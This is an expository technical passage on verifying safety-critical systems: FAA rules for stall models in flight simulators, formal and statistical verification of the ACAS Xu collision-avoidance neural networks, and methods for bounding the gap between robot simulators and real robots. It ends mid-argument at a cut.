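Full stalls can be dangerous to measure in flight, even when simulators are required to model them. The aircraft maker Embraer told the FAA that test crews can fly some full stalls only with extra safety equipment, such as a parachute on the tail. Deploying the parachute changes the recovery that the engineers want to record. During certification tests, Embraer also does not fly full stalls with the protection system unavailable if the aircraft's characteristics make that unsafe.

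Small differences in how an aircraft enters a stall can change what it does next, and so can wear and small differences in the setting of its control surfaces. The same aircraft may roll 10 degrees left in one stall and 20 degrees right in another, so a simulator model that exactly reproduced even a complete recording of one stall could still be wrong about the next.

The FAA therefore requires the simulator to reproduce the particular aircraft type's warning signs before the stall, but beyond the stall the model need only be "exemplar", meaning typical enough of the type for the training to work. If the aircraft tends to roll, the simulator must roll too, so that the student learns to lower the angle of attack before correcting the roll. The exact direction and size of the roll matter less, because the correct first response is the same.

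Developers may use engineering analysis to model flight beyond the stall, and a test pilot then judges whether the model behaves like the aircraft. The pilot must have stalled an aircraft covered by the same type rating, the licence category for closely related aircraft. The FAA allows exceptions for older aircraft if no suitable pilot can be found. It does not accept experience gained in another simulator, because a pilot trained that way could approve a model that has the same errors as that simulator.

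This kind of judgement can reveal faults that a check of stall speed would miss. In an FAA study of a Boeing 737-800 simulator, ten test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft all stressed the importance of reproducing its strong shaking. Operators sometimes turn the shaking down to make simulator parts last longer. The researchers raised it by a factor of 2.5 and ran about 700 stalls over five weeks, with no reported damage. The FAA refused to let operators reduce the shaking at will, but it allowed limits where the shaking would put the equipment or the people inside at risk.

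The French aircraft maker Dassault said that flight-test data may not exist for some stalls. It objected to treating extrapolation as representative of an aircraft type, because the real behaviour might be very different. Since data was missing, the FAA dropped its proposed objective tests of stalls in cruise and in turning flight for existing simulators, and required a test pilot's assessment instead. The training company FlightSafety asked about release from liability if a stall model built by analysis proved inadequate. The FAA replied that it had no authority to grant a release, and that simulator makers already used known physics to represent conditions that differ from those tested, with satisfactory results. This is a reasonable defence of the general method, but it is weaker for stalls, which the FAA itself described as unstable and sensitive to small changes. The FAA's study gives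 more direct support, because it found that models built by analysis and thoroughly checked by an expert pilot could be used effectively for stall training.

A test pilot's approval can establish that the simulator shows the right warning signs and requires the right recovery in the stalls the pilot tries. The FAA asks pilots to concentrate on the aircraft configurations and stall entries that instructors will probably use. Approval does not provide a measured error or a bound like the one from 300 clean runs. Pilots' experience has some of the same gaps as the flight-test data. Few test pilots will have held an airliner in a stall for 30 seconds while fighting the stick pusher, so their approval is weakest as evidence for the states that Flight 3407 reached.

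The FAA does not require a test pilot to assess every simulator. A pilot can approve the stall model on the developer's engineering simulator, and each training simulator must reproduce its results in objective tests. These tests show that the airline has installed the approved model correctly, but they add no evidence about the real aircraft. The approval stays valid until someone changes the model. If both data and reliable analysis are lacking, the model's supplier can declare the gap, and the simulator may be restricted to certain stall manoeuvres.

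## Collision-avoidance networks: correct outputs and unsafe flights

A collision-avoidance system must keep aircraft from getting dangerously close to each other. Defining those dangerous states takes no flight-test data, but it is much harder to determine whether aircraft that follow the system's advice can reach them. For a set of small neural networks that advise a drone when to turn, researchers have tried proving facts about single outputs, simulating millions of encounters, and working backwards from collisions. The networks passed most of the checks on single outputs, but the backward search still found encounters in which the drone came within 500 feet of another aircraft. In one of these, the drone would have been safe if it had ignored the advice.

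### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and advises them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, is already an international standard. TCAS follows hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a table (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). To compute the table, engineers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for alerts. They then work backward from the moment of collision, calculating the expected total penalty for each possible advisory in each state. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

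ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft, and it can tell a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend. The turning logic describes an encounter with seven variables:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft)
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
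- the previous advisory

Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (a turn at 3 degrees per second).

The table for this logic took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. In work sponsored by the FAA, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen studied replacing the table with neural networks (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). The version that other researchers later analysed has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five variables and scores every advisory. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

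These 45 networks are research prototypes that compress an early version of ACAS Xu. The standardised ACAS X uses tables instead, so a failure of the networks is not a failure of the system that aircraft carry. Researchers also study two other sets of networks, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these two sets as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. A result for HCAS or VCAS does not carry over to the 45 networks.

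### Checking one output at a time

An open-loop property specifies what a network must output for a given set of inputs. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the drone, the network must not output "clear of conflict". The inputs vary continuously, so a proof has to cover infinitely many of them.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues produced proofs of this kind for the 45 networks. Each network contains 300 simple units, and each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods would settle the question. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

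The Reluplex algorithm puts off choosing between each unit's two cases. While it searches for an input that breaks the property, it temporarily lets some units have outputs that don't match their inputs. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

Two properties about an intruder directly ahead held on all 42 networks checked. Another property held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four others. A property about distant, slow intruders failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn after the intruder is no longer a threat. The program used floating-point arithmetic and checked the rounding error, so its results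 fall slightly short of a mathematical guarantee.

The 45 networks are still a common benchmark for this kind of analysis. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses them to test a method that bounds the probability of an unsafe output.

The 35 failures show that a network can break an open-loop property and be harmless. It can also be dangerous while satisfying such properties, because safety depends on the whole flight, when the network runs in closed loop for a minute or more. The drone can turn every second, as the property requires, and still be too slow to get out of the way.

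### Working backwards from a collision

Closed-loop verification has to follow the aircraft and the networks together. Forward reachability analysis begins with all the starting states and computes the set of states the system could occupy after one step, then after two, and so on. If no set contains a collision, the system is safe for that length of time. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so most programs compute simpler sets that are somewhat too large.

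Backward reachability analysis starts from collisions and computes which earlier states could have led to them. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish states that may lead to a target from states that must lead there whatever the disturbances. An engineer needs to find every state that may lead to a collision to rule one out, and states that must lead to a destination to guarantee that a vehicle reaches it. Both kinds are hard to compute for a neural network because many different inputs produce the same advisory, and the analysis has to find all of them.

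Bak and Tran (2022) got round this problem in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* by rounding the state before the network receives it, which they call quantisation. In their first search, they divided positions into steps of 500 feet, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. All the states in one cell of this grid get the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell. The method then has five steps:

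1. Divide all the collision states into cells. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. Go back one second. While the drone follows a fixed turn command, its motion is linear, and the state one second earlier is x(t − 1) = e^(−A) x(t), where the matrix A depends on the command.
3. Run the networks on the earlier cells. If they would have issued a different advisory there, that history is impossible, and the program discards it.
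4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the networks' operating range. In the latter case, the program has found an encounter that leads from a legitimate start to a collision.
5. Replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the failure is real. If they don't, make the grid finer and search again.

The first search had 4 position cells, 11 drone speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion. Their combinations give 1,267,200 sets of collision states to trace back.

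Bak and Tran prove that if they keep refining the grid, they will eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original one. A proof of safety covers only the rounded system, but it would apply in flight if the aircraft's software did the same rounding. They suggest that this design could be attractive for certification.

The conditions were chosen to be as easy as possible for the networks. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed, follows every advisory perfectly and immediately, and has error-free sensors. A real system has to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

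### Four near-collisions and one proof

The search covered drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. On a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks failed. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters in detail, including two from later searches of narrower speed ranges.

| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
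|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone had left the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The drone kept turning right during the last few seconds, when the turn was bringing it closer |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the end |

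In the encounter with the 140 ft/s drone, the networks may have had too little warning. Bak and Tran suggest extending the operating range, which would probably require retraining the networks. Another possibility is an advisory not to turn, since "clear of conflict" leaves the drone free to manoeuvre.

The encounter in which the advisories turned the drone back is more worrying. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, according to a calculation from the published starting values. Instead, the networks commanded a right turn for most of a minute, and the aircraft ended 254 feet apart. Engineers commonly judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

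The encounter with the slow intruder has a different likely cause. The networks receive θ as a number from −π to π, and both ends of this range mean that the intruder is directly behind. As the intruder crossed that position, its direction barely changed, but θ jumped from one end of the range to the other and the advisory reversed. An open-loop check might find nothing wrong with the advisory on either side of the jump, because the harm comes from switching between the two.

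These encounters vary in their relevance to real flying. In three of them the intruder flies at roughly the speed of sound, and few drones will ever meet such an aircraft. In the fourth, the drone flies at 66 knots and the intruder at 231, both ordinary speeds. The encounter with the fast drone also barely counts as a failure, because the final distance was 498.5 feet and the limit is 500.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. With a finer grid and the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they showed in about 32 minutes that the rounded system was safe. But they checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole danger zone in less than half a second, so a full proof would need to cover the moments between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could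 extend the analysis to do this.

They also compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of HCAS, which took 227 hours of processor time for a single pair of speeds. For the same pair, they proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two hours of processor time across all 128 virtual processors.

The replays used the networks, not the original table, so Bak and Tran's results do not show whether the failures came from the table itself or from its compression into the networks.

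### Random encounters and the likeliest failure

Before anyone searched backwards, engineers relied on Monte Carlo simulation, running many encounters drawn at random from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of such a model draws the starting positions and speeds, and another draws the changes from each moment to the next.

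Julian and colleagues tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters of this kind, including sensor noise. Bak and Tran report that the probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 10,000. This helps estimate risk, but it does not show whether the noise or the networks caused the near-collisions.

For a direct comparison, Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own ideal conditions, drawing speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft at changing relative altitudes, the average was only 0.07, or about seven in all 150 million runs, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. By the formula (1 − r)^N from the cart example, a batch with none correctly shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2 encounters in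 a million end in a near-collision, even though some do.

The random runs also found a narrower range of failures. In 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, every failure involved an intruder flying at least 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure with an intruder at 390. The fastest drone in a failing random encounter flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure at 882. An engineer with only the random results might conclude that the networks are safe against slower intruders.

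Adaptive stress testing is a compromise between the two approaches. Lee and colleagues introduced it for aircraft collision avoidance in 2015 and developed it further in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). It runs an ordinary simulator, but a search program chooses the disturbances, such as the intruder's manoeuvres, instead of drawing them at random. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, it looks for the sequence of disturbances x that solves

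maximise p(x), subject to the run ending in failure,

where p(x) is the probability of the sequence under the encounter model. While a run is still safe, the program can use the distance between the aircraft as a guide and try to reduce it. Once it has found a collision, it tries to find a more probable one.

Suppose the aircraft collide if the intruder makes either one manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or ten separate manoeuvres that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The sequence of ten has a probability of only 1 in 10 billion, so the search should rank the single manoeuvre higher. This helps engineers concentrate on the failures that are more likely to happen. The backward search does not rank failures by probability, so it treats encounters with near-supersonic intruders the same as any others.

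Lee and colleagues belonged to the ACAS X validation team and tested prototypes supplied by the FAA. They searched encounters with two and three aircraft. They also ran differential tests against TCAS, searching for encounters that one system handled and the other did not.

The method depends heavily on the encounter model. If the model gives a manoeuvre too low a probability, the search will tend to avoid it. The most likely failure may also account for very little of the total risk, if thousands of less likely failures add up to more.

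A failure found by any of these methods shows that the system can fail under the simulated conditions, but not how often it does.

A search that finds no failure proves less, and how much it proves depends on the search method. If independent random runs all finish without a failure, they put an upper bound on the failure rate, as they did for the cart. Adaptive stress testing gives no such bound, because the program chooses each run based on earlier ones and may have searched mostly where there are no failures. A backward search that checks every possible history proves that no failure exists, but only for the rounded system and the modelled aircraft.

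### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made closed-loop proofs faster, mostly on systems other than ACAS Xu. In the preprint *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present a program called CLIPPER. At each time step, the program computes a box that contains every state the system could have reached. If the box touches an unsafe state, the system may be unsafe, or the box may just be too large. CLIPPER then splits the problem into smaller parts and computes tighter bounds for each.

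The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition, including cruise control, an aircraft and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre. ACAS Xu was not among them. In four of the problems, the requirement does not hold. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for all four and proved the requirement in six of the other eight. CORA, the strongest of the existing programs, produced a result on eight of the 12.

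No program solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. The quadrotor is one of the largest systems in the set, with 12 state variables, but the docking problem has only four, so the number of variables is evidently not the only difficulty. CLIPPER's boxes fit poorly when the set of reachable states rotates, and CORA was faster on several problems where vehicles turn. This weakness would probably matter for ACAS Xu, which works entirely by turning. Akinwande and colleagues stress that an inconclusive result does not mean a system is unsafe.

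Progress on backward analysis has been slower. The FABRIC paper combines it with forward analysis and reports large improvements over earlier methods. *BernBRS* (2026) provides certified backward analysis for networks built from a particular type of polynomial, and its examples include a simplified model of a running robot. Its introduction still calls the general problem notoriously difficult. Bak and Tran avoided much of that difficulty because ACAS Xu has few inputs and simple flight equations, so their speed is a poor guide to performance on larger systems.

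Another approach computes, for each state, whether any safe continuation exists. Standard programs do this on a grid, which grows too quickly with the number of state variables to handle more than a few. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) replaces the grid with a search over extreme control inputs and trains a network on the results. This works for systems with up to 13 state variables. The trained network is an approximation, so its output still needs checking before it can serve as a safety guarantee.

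### The intruder, the sensors and the pilot

All these proofs hold only for the aircraft, sensors and people in their models. Bak and Tran assume ideal conditions, which makes their counterexamples more convincing because a noisy sensor or a slow pilot can't have caused the failures. But these conditions also weaken their proof of safety, which covers only an intruder that never turns, while a real one might.

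If the intruder could do anything instead of only flying straight, no proof of safety would be possible. Bak and Tran point out that a faster aircraft trying to hit the drone can do so whatever the networks advise. A useful proof must therefore exclude some manoeuvres, and someone has to decide which ones are reasonable. The ACAS X table uses probabilities instead. Its designers assumed that intruders accelerate at random and that large accelerations are rare. This let them avoid ruling out any manoeuvre, but it gave them an estimate of risk rather than a guarantee.

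Pilots are difficult to model too. TCAS uses an assumed pilot delay of five seconds, the ACAS X calculation treats the delay as random, and Bak and Tran's model sets it to zero. During a five-second delay, an intruder closing at 1,100 feet per second would come 5,500 feet nearer, and the aircraft would miss 7.5 degrees of a weak turn. Sometimes the crew does not follow the advisory at all. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another.

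The earlier analysis of HCAS used a method that can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, but its published proof fixed the speeds of both aircraft. Bak and Tran covered the full range of speeds but left out the errors and delays.

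## Measuring the gap between a robot simulator and the robot

The proofs about collision-avoidance networks apply to a real drone only if it moves like the simulated one. Robot engineers have the same problem, but they can often measure the mismatch because a small robot is cheap to run and does little damage when it fails. They start the robot and the simulator in the same state, give both the same command and compare the results. The difference is the simulation gap, often called the sim-to-real gap.

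Engineers can measure the gap at only a limited number of states, but the robot will pass through others in use. To cover those, they can make a statistical claim about states drawn at random or assume that the gap changes only gradually from one state to the next.

### The largest error in 600 samples

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap statistically. They tested a four-legged walking robot and the small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that outside researchers can use remotely. Their simulator modeled each robot as a unicycle, which is a point with a position and a heading, controlled by commands for forward speed and turning rate. On the walking robot, a separate controller turned these commands into leg movements 1,000 times a second, and the researchers compared simulated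 and actual positions and headings every tenth of a second.

Their method has five steps:

1. Pick a random position on the floor, drive the robot to within 10 centimetres of it and record the robot's state.
2. Pick a random command, give it to the robot and the simulator, and measure how far apart the two resulting states are.
3. Let the robot continue under that command for a second or more, so that the next sample is nearly independent of this one.
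4. After N samples, take the largest difference, Λ.
5. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the simulator, and test the controller in this widened simulator.

The argument for clean runs also applies here. The chance that all N samples miss the worst fraction ε of possible errors is (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new sample exceeds Λ, the largest sampled error, is at most ε.

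For the wheeled robots, Akella and colleagues used 600 samples and found a Λ of 0.198, a single number that combines errors in position and heading. Since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.049, they could claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of steps have a gap smaller than this. As a check, 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 samples they collected. For the walking robot, they took 100 samples, and since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048, the corresponding claim covers at least 97% of steps.

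They then looked for controllers that could steer each robot through random obstacle courses. The wheeled robot had to reach one of three goals on an 8-by-5 grid with ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots. The walking robot had one goal and five obstacles on a 5-by-5 grid. Their target was a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, which requires 300 runs without a failure. For each robot, they tried at least ten sets of controllers in the widened simulator and kept one that met the target.

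Trying ten controllers weakens that claim. A controller that fails more than 1% of the time has up to a 5% chance of passing, so with ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. The researchers also ran 20,000 random scenarios for each final controller, and the results were consistent with the claim, which largely resolves this problem.

The controllers succeeded without further tuning in all 40 trials on the real wheeled robots and all 10 on the real walking robot. These results are encouraging, but with so few trials, the bound for clean runs gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 7.5% for the wheeled robots and below 30% for the walking robot. The 99% figure therefore depends on the widened simulator.

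### From one step to a whole run

The bound on the gap applies to a single step, but the simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps. If the gap exceeds Λ on 0.5% of steps, a 200-step run will contain one such step on average. At 3%, the rate for the walking robot, it will contain six on average. To keep the chance of any excess in a run below 1%, an engineer could aim for a rate of 1 step in 20,000, but confirming that rate would take about 60,000 samples. A single large error need not cause a crash, so the risk of a crash may be much lower, though the theory doesn't provide an estimate.

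The widened simulator may also be too easy a test for the controller. It draws a new random disturbance at each step, so the disturbances partly cancel. Over 200 steps, independent errors typically add up to about 14 times the size of one error (roughly the square root of 200). A robot with a misaligned wheel errs in the same direction every time, so its errors can add up to 200 times the size of one. A controller that receives the robot's position can correct much of this drift, but the random disturbances hardly test whether it does.

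Finally, the 99.5% applies to states and commands sampled the way the researchers sampled them. A controller in use picks its own commands, and it may turn sharply near obstacles much more often than a random sample would. The gap also depends on the floor. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), an earlier study of walking robots, used measured gaps to tell environments apart, so a bound measured on a laboratory floor is poor evidence about the gap on gravel.

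### Bounding the gap between samples

Engineers who want a bound at every state and action have to assume something about the places they did not measure. The usual assumption is that the gap is Lipschitz continuous, which puts a cap on how fast it can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for every pair of points x and x′. Suppose a robot and its simulator differ by 3 millimetres at a speed of 1 metre per second, and the gap can change by at most 10 millimetres for each additional metre per second. At 1.2 metres per second, the gap is then at most 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 5 millimetres, even if nobody has measured it there.

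Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, use this idea to compute a simulation-gap function, which bounds the gap for each state and action. They choose a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance h of a grid point. From each grid point, they run both models for one step under every allowed command. They then fit a curve that lies above all the measured gaps and add a safety margin of L × h. L is the sum of the constants for the gap and the curve, because both the gap and the curve can change between grid points.

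A controller can use this function to be cautious only where the model is poor. The design method also requires the controller to succeed against every disturbance within the bound, including one that always pushes in the same direction. This requirement is stricter than handling the random disturbances in the study by Akella and colleagues.

The method's first test was a pendulum. The largest bound on the error in its angular velocity was 0.203 with a grid spacing h of 0.011, and 0.066 with a spacing of 0.0056. At the finer spacing, the margin was 7.4 × 0.0056, or about 0.041, so nearly two-thirds of the bound came from the assumption about L and the rest from the measured gaps. Engineers can shrink the margin by refining the grid, but halving the spacing takes 4 times as many grid points for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and 4,096 times as many for a quadrotor with 12.

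In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) replaced the fitted curve with a neural network, because a curve of the wrong shape can make the bound far too large. They tested it on a robot with wheels that let it move sideways. A controller designed without the gap function hit an obstacle, while one designed with it reached the target. The margin was still large. For motion in one direction, the published constants add about 0.20 to the network's output, which was at most 0.11.

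In all these experiments, the researchers measured the gap between a few simple equations and a detailed physics simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet, which they assumed was close to reality. They left measurements on real robots for future work.

### Where the constant comes from

The proof behind a simulation-gap function needs a value of L that is valid everywhere. The researchers estimated L from a finite number of samples, essentially by looking at how steeply the gap changes between them. The 2024 paper's "100% correctness guarantees" hold only if this estimate is high enough. If the gap jumps, for example when a wheel hits a kerb, no finite value is high enough.

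A later version of the method comes with a confidence level, which might seem to cover this risk. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, noticed that their earlier method ignored random variation in the simulator. When they ran a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same starting state, it collided 44 times. The new method repeats each measurement 1,000 times and bounds the gap between the simple model and the average result. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n results is off by more than δ with a probability of at most

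M / (δ² n),

where M is a cap on the variance of a single result. With a controller based on the new bound, none of 1,000 runs collided. With 95% confidence, the collision rate from that starting state in Gazebo is therefore at most 0.3%.

The paper reports a 95.95% guarantee for the wheeled robot. This figure accounts for random error in the averages, which Chebyshev's inequality bounds for one state and action at a time, not for the whole grid at once. It does not account for an estimate of L that is too low or for differences between Gazebo and a real floor. It also applies to the average path, and any single run may deviate from that path. The figure is doubtful even for the averages, because the formula gives 7% for the printed position variance cap of 0.007, while the paper reports 0.28%. At least one of the printed values is probably wrong.

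### Tubes around simulated runs

A single-step bound becomes useful for safety when engineers extend it to a whole run. The result is a reachable tube, a series of sets for each moment of the run, like those in forward reachability analysis.

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) builds tubes around simulated runs of cars without access to the equations inside the simulator. The program runs the simulator from a few starting states and estimates how quickly neighbouring runs can drift apart. It does this by fitting c and k in a bound of the form c·e^(kt), where t is time. It then surrounds each run with a tube wide enough to hold its neighbours.

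According to *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), ln(1/δ)/ε runs are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the learned drift bound fails for at most a fraction ε of the starting points. With 20 runs and 95% confidence, that fraction is 15%. In the experiments, 15 to 20 runs usually gave a bound that worked for nearly all simulations, which is much better than the theoretical guarantee. Fan and colleagues still state that their safety proof is sound only if the learned bound is correct.

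### Two robots with the same data

All these methods rely on assumptions about unmeasured states. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper is a preprint, mostly by researchers at the Technical University of Munich.

In this setting, a robot is about to carry out a fixed plan, such as the block of commands that some learned policies issue all at once. A program called a certifier checks the plan in advance, using a simulator and a small set of measurements of single steps by the real robot. It must either return a tube for the plan or decline.

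The proof constructs two robots that the certifier cannot tell apart:

1. Correct the simulator so that it agrees with every measurement. Run the plan in it and list the state and command at each step.
2. Find a step, say the eighth, whose state and command nobody has measured. Draw a ball around that point, small enough to contain no measurement and no other step of the plan.
3. Define a smooth bump that has height 1 at the centre of the ball and falls to 0 before the edge.
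4. Let the first robot move like the corrected simulator, plus a times the bump. Let the second move like the corrected simulator, minus a times the bump.

Both robots match all the data, because the bump is zero at every measured point. They follow the same path until the eighth step, which leaves them 2a apart. The certifier receives the same data for both, so it must return the same tube, which has to be at least 2a wide to contain both robots. The data don't limit how large a can be.

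It follows that a certifier cannot have all three of these properties:

- Its tube contains the real path for every robot that fits the data.
- Its tube has a finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the simulator's error away from the measurements.

A bound can have any two of the three properties. An infinitely wide tube needs no assumptions but is useless. Akella and colleagues' bound may fail on a small share of steps, so it lacks the first property. Simulation-gap functions lack the third because they assume a value for L.

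The proof works even if the nearest measurement is a millimetre away, because the bump can be as sharp as we like. Few real machines have errors that sharp, so Huang and colleagues also prove a version that limits the size, slope and curvature of the error. In a small enough ball, the limit on curvature means that halving the radius cuts the largest possible bump to a quarter, so measurements close to the plan help a great deal.

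Even in this version, the tube needs some minimum width, and the robot's later motion can increase that width. For example, a heading error of 1 degree puts a robot about 17 centimetres off course after 10 metres. In a numerical test on a simulated car, the proof could be applied to 64 combinations of step and state variable, and it gave a positive minimum width for all of them. The largest minimum half-width was about 4 centimetres.

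### Why data can refute a Lipschitz bound but not establish it

Huang and colleagues built a certifier, ForeReach, that requires the user to supply a Lipschitz bound on the simulator's error. Before using the bound, the program compares every pair of measurements. If the errors at two points differ by more than

L × (distance between the points) + 2σ,

where σ is the largest possible measurement error, then either L or σ is too small. Suppose the user claims that the error changes by at most 10 millimetres per metre per second, and that measurements are accurate to 1 millimetre. Two measurements taken 0.1 metres per second apart can then differ by at most 1 + 2 = 3 millimetres. A difference of 4 millimetres refutes the claim.

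The claim may be false even if no pair breaks the limit. A steep bump between the measurements, like the one in the proof about the two robots, can be made tall enough that its slope exceeds L. The measurements stay the same, so the test still passes.

Estimating L from the data does not avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues tried three published slope estimators on an example in which the simulator's error was flat at all measured speeds and rose at higher ones. All three estimated a slope of zero. They did not test the estimator that Sangeerth and Jagtap used, but it also relies on sampled slopes, which would all have been zero here. Sangeerth and Jagtap's dense grid offers some protection, because any bump the samples miss has to fit between neighbouring grid points, but a few measurements from a real robot offer much less.

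A valid bound has to come from other knowledge. An engineer who knows the form of the robot's equations and a range for each parameter can compute the steepest slope those ranges allow. The ranges need not be very narrow. In a test on the simulated car, ForeReach certified 99.3% of the safe plans when the design parameters could vary by 5% either way, and 87.0% when they could vary by 20%. In neither case did it certify an unsafe plan in the untested region. But the equations must have the right form, and a few measurements can't confirm that either.

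### Methods that stayed confident while wrong

Huang and colleagues compared ForeReach with other methods on two benchmarks, a moving point with four state variables and a car with six. In both, a second simulation with known equations stood in for the real system, so the researchers could derive a valid Lipschitz bound and check every tube against the true path.

In each benchmark, some plans stayed in a corridor of states that the measurements covered, while others entered a region with no measurements nearby. For the car, the corridor contained hard turns in one direction, and the plans that left it turned hard in the other direction. The simple model ignores the tyre slip that occurs in hard turns.

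Global calibration, the simplest alternative to ForeReach, derives one error bound from all the measurements and applies it everywhere. On the moving point, it certified every plan in the unmeasured region, but none of its tubes contained the true path, and half of the plans it certified were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of those plans, while certifying 99.8% of the safe plans in the corridor.

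The table shows results for the car with 400 measurements, averaged over ten repetitions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction with an error bar.

| Method | Unmeasured region: completed tubes that contained the true path | Corridor: safe plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% | 98% |
| Global calibration | 4% | 98% |
| Separate calibration for each region | 90% | 7% |
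| Gaussian process, error bars of two standard deviations | 1% | 100% |
| Gaussian process, error bars of three standard deviations | 10% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz-based tubes | 100% | 0% |

More data made global calibration worse in the unmeasured region. The share of its tubes there that contained the true path fell from 42% with 25 measurements to 4% with 400. The extra measurements all came from places already sampled, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about turns in the other direction. With the same increase in data, the share of safe corridor plans it certified rose from 7% to 98%, so an engineer who looked only at the corridor would have seen steady improvement.

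ForeReach's 100% in the unmeasured region counts only completed tubes. For about 95% of the plans there, the program stopped before finishing a tube because the plan left the range in which the Lipschitz bound applied. The tubes it completed for the other 5% were too wide to certify. ForeReach also had a correct bound derived from the equations, which the calibration methods did not use, so the comparison reflects that knowledge as much as the quality of the algorithm.

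When the researchers supplied a bound that was 31.7 times too small, the pairwise test did not flag it, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. When they halved the bound again, the test flagged it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

### The circularity objection

To test the states a robot can reach, an engineer has to know which states those are, and usually computes them with a model. But the tests are supposed to show whether that model is accurate, so the reasoning appears circular.

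Suppose a simulator underestimates how much a walking robot slips. The simulated robot stays on a path, so engineers measure the gap between simulator and robot only along the path, where it is small. The real robot slides off the path onto loose ground, where the gap is large. The engineers didn't measure the gap there because the simulator's error led them to expect the robot to stay on the path.

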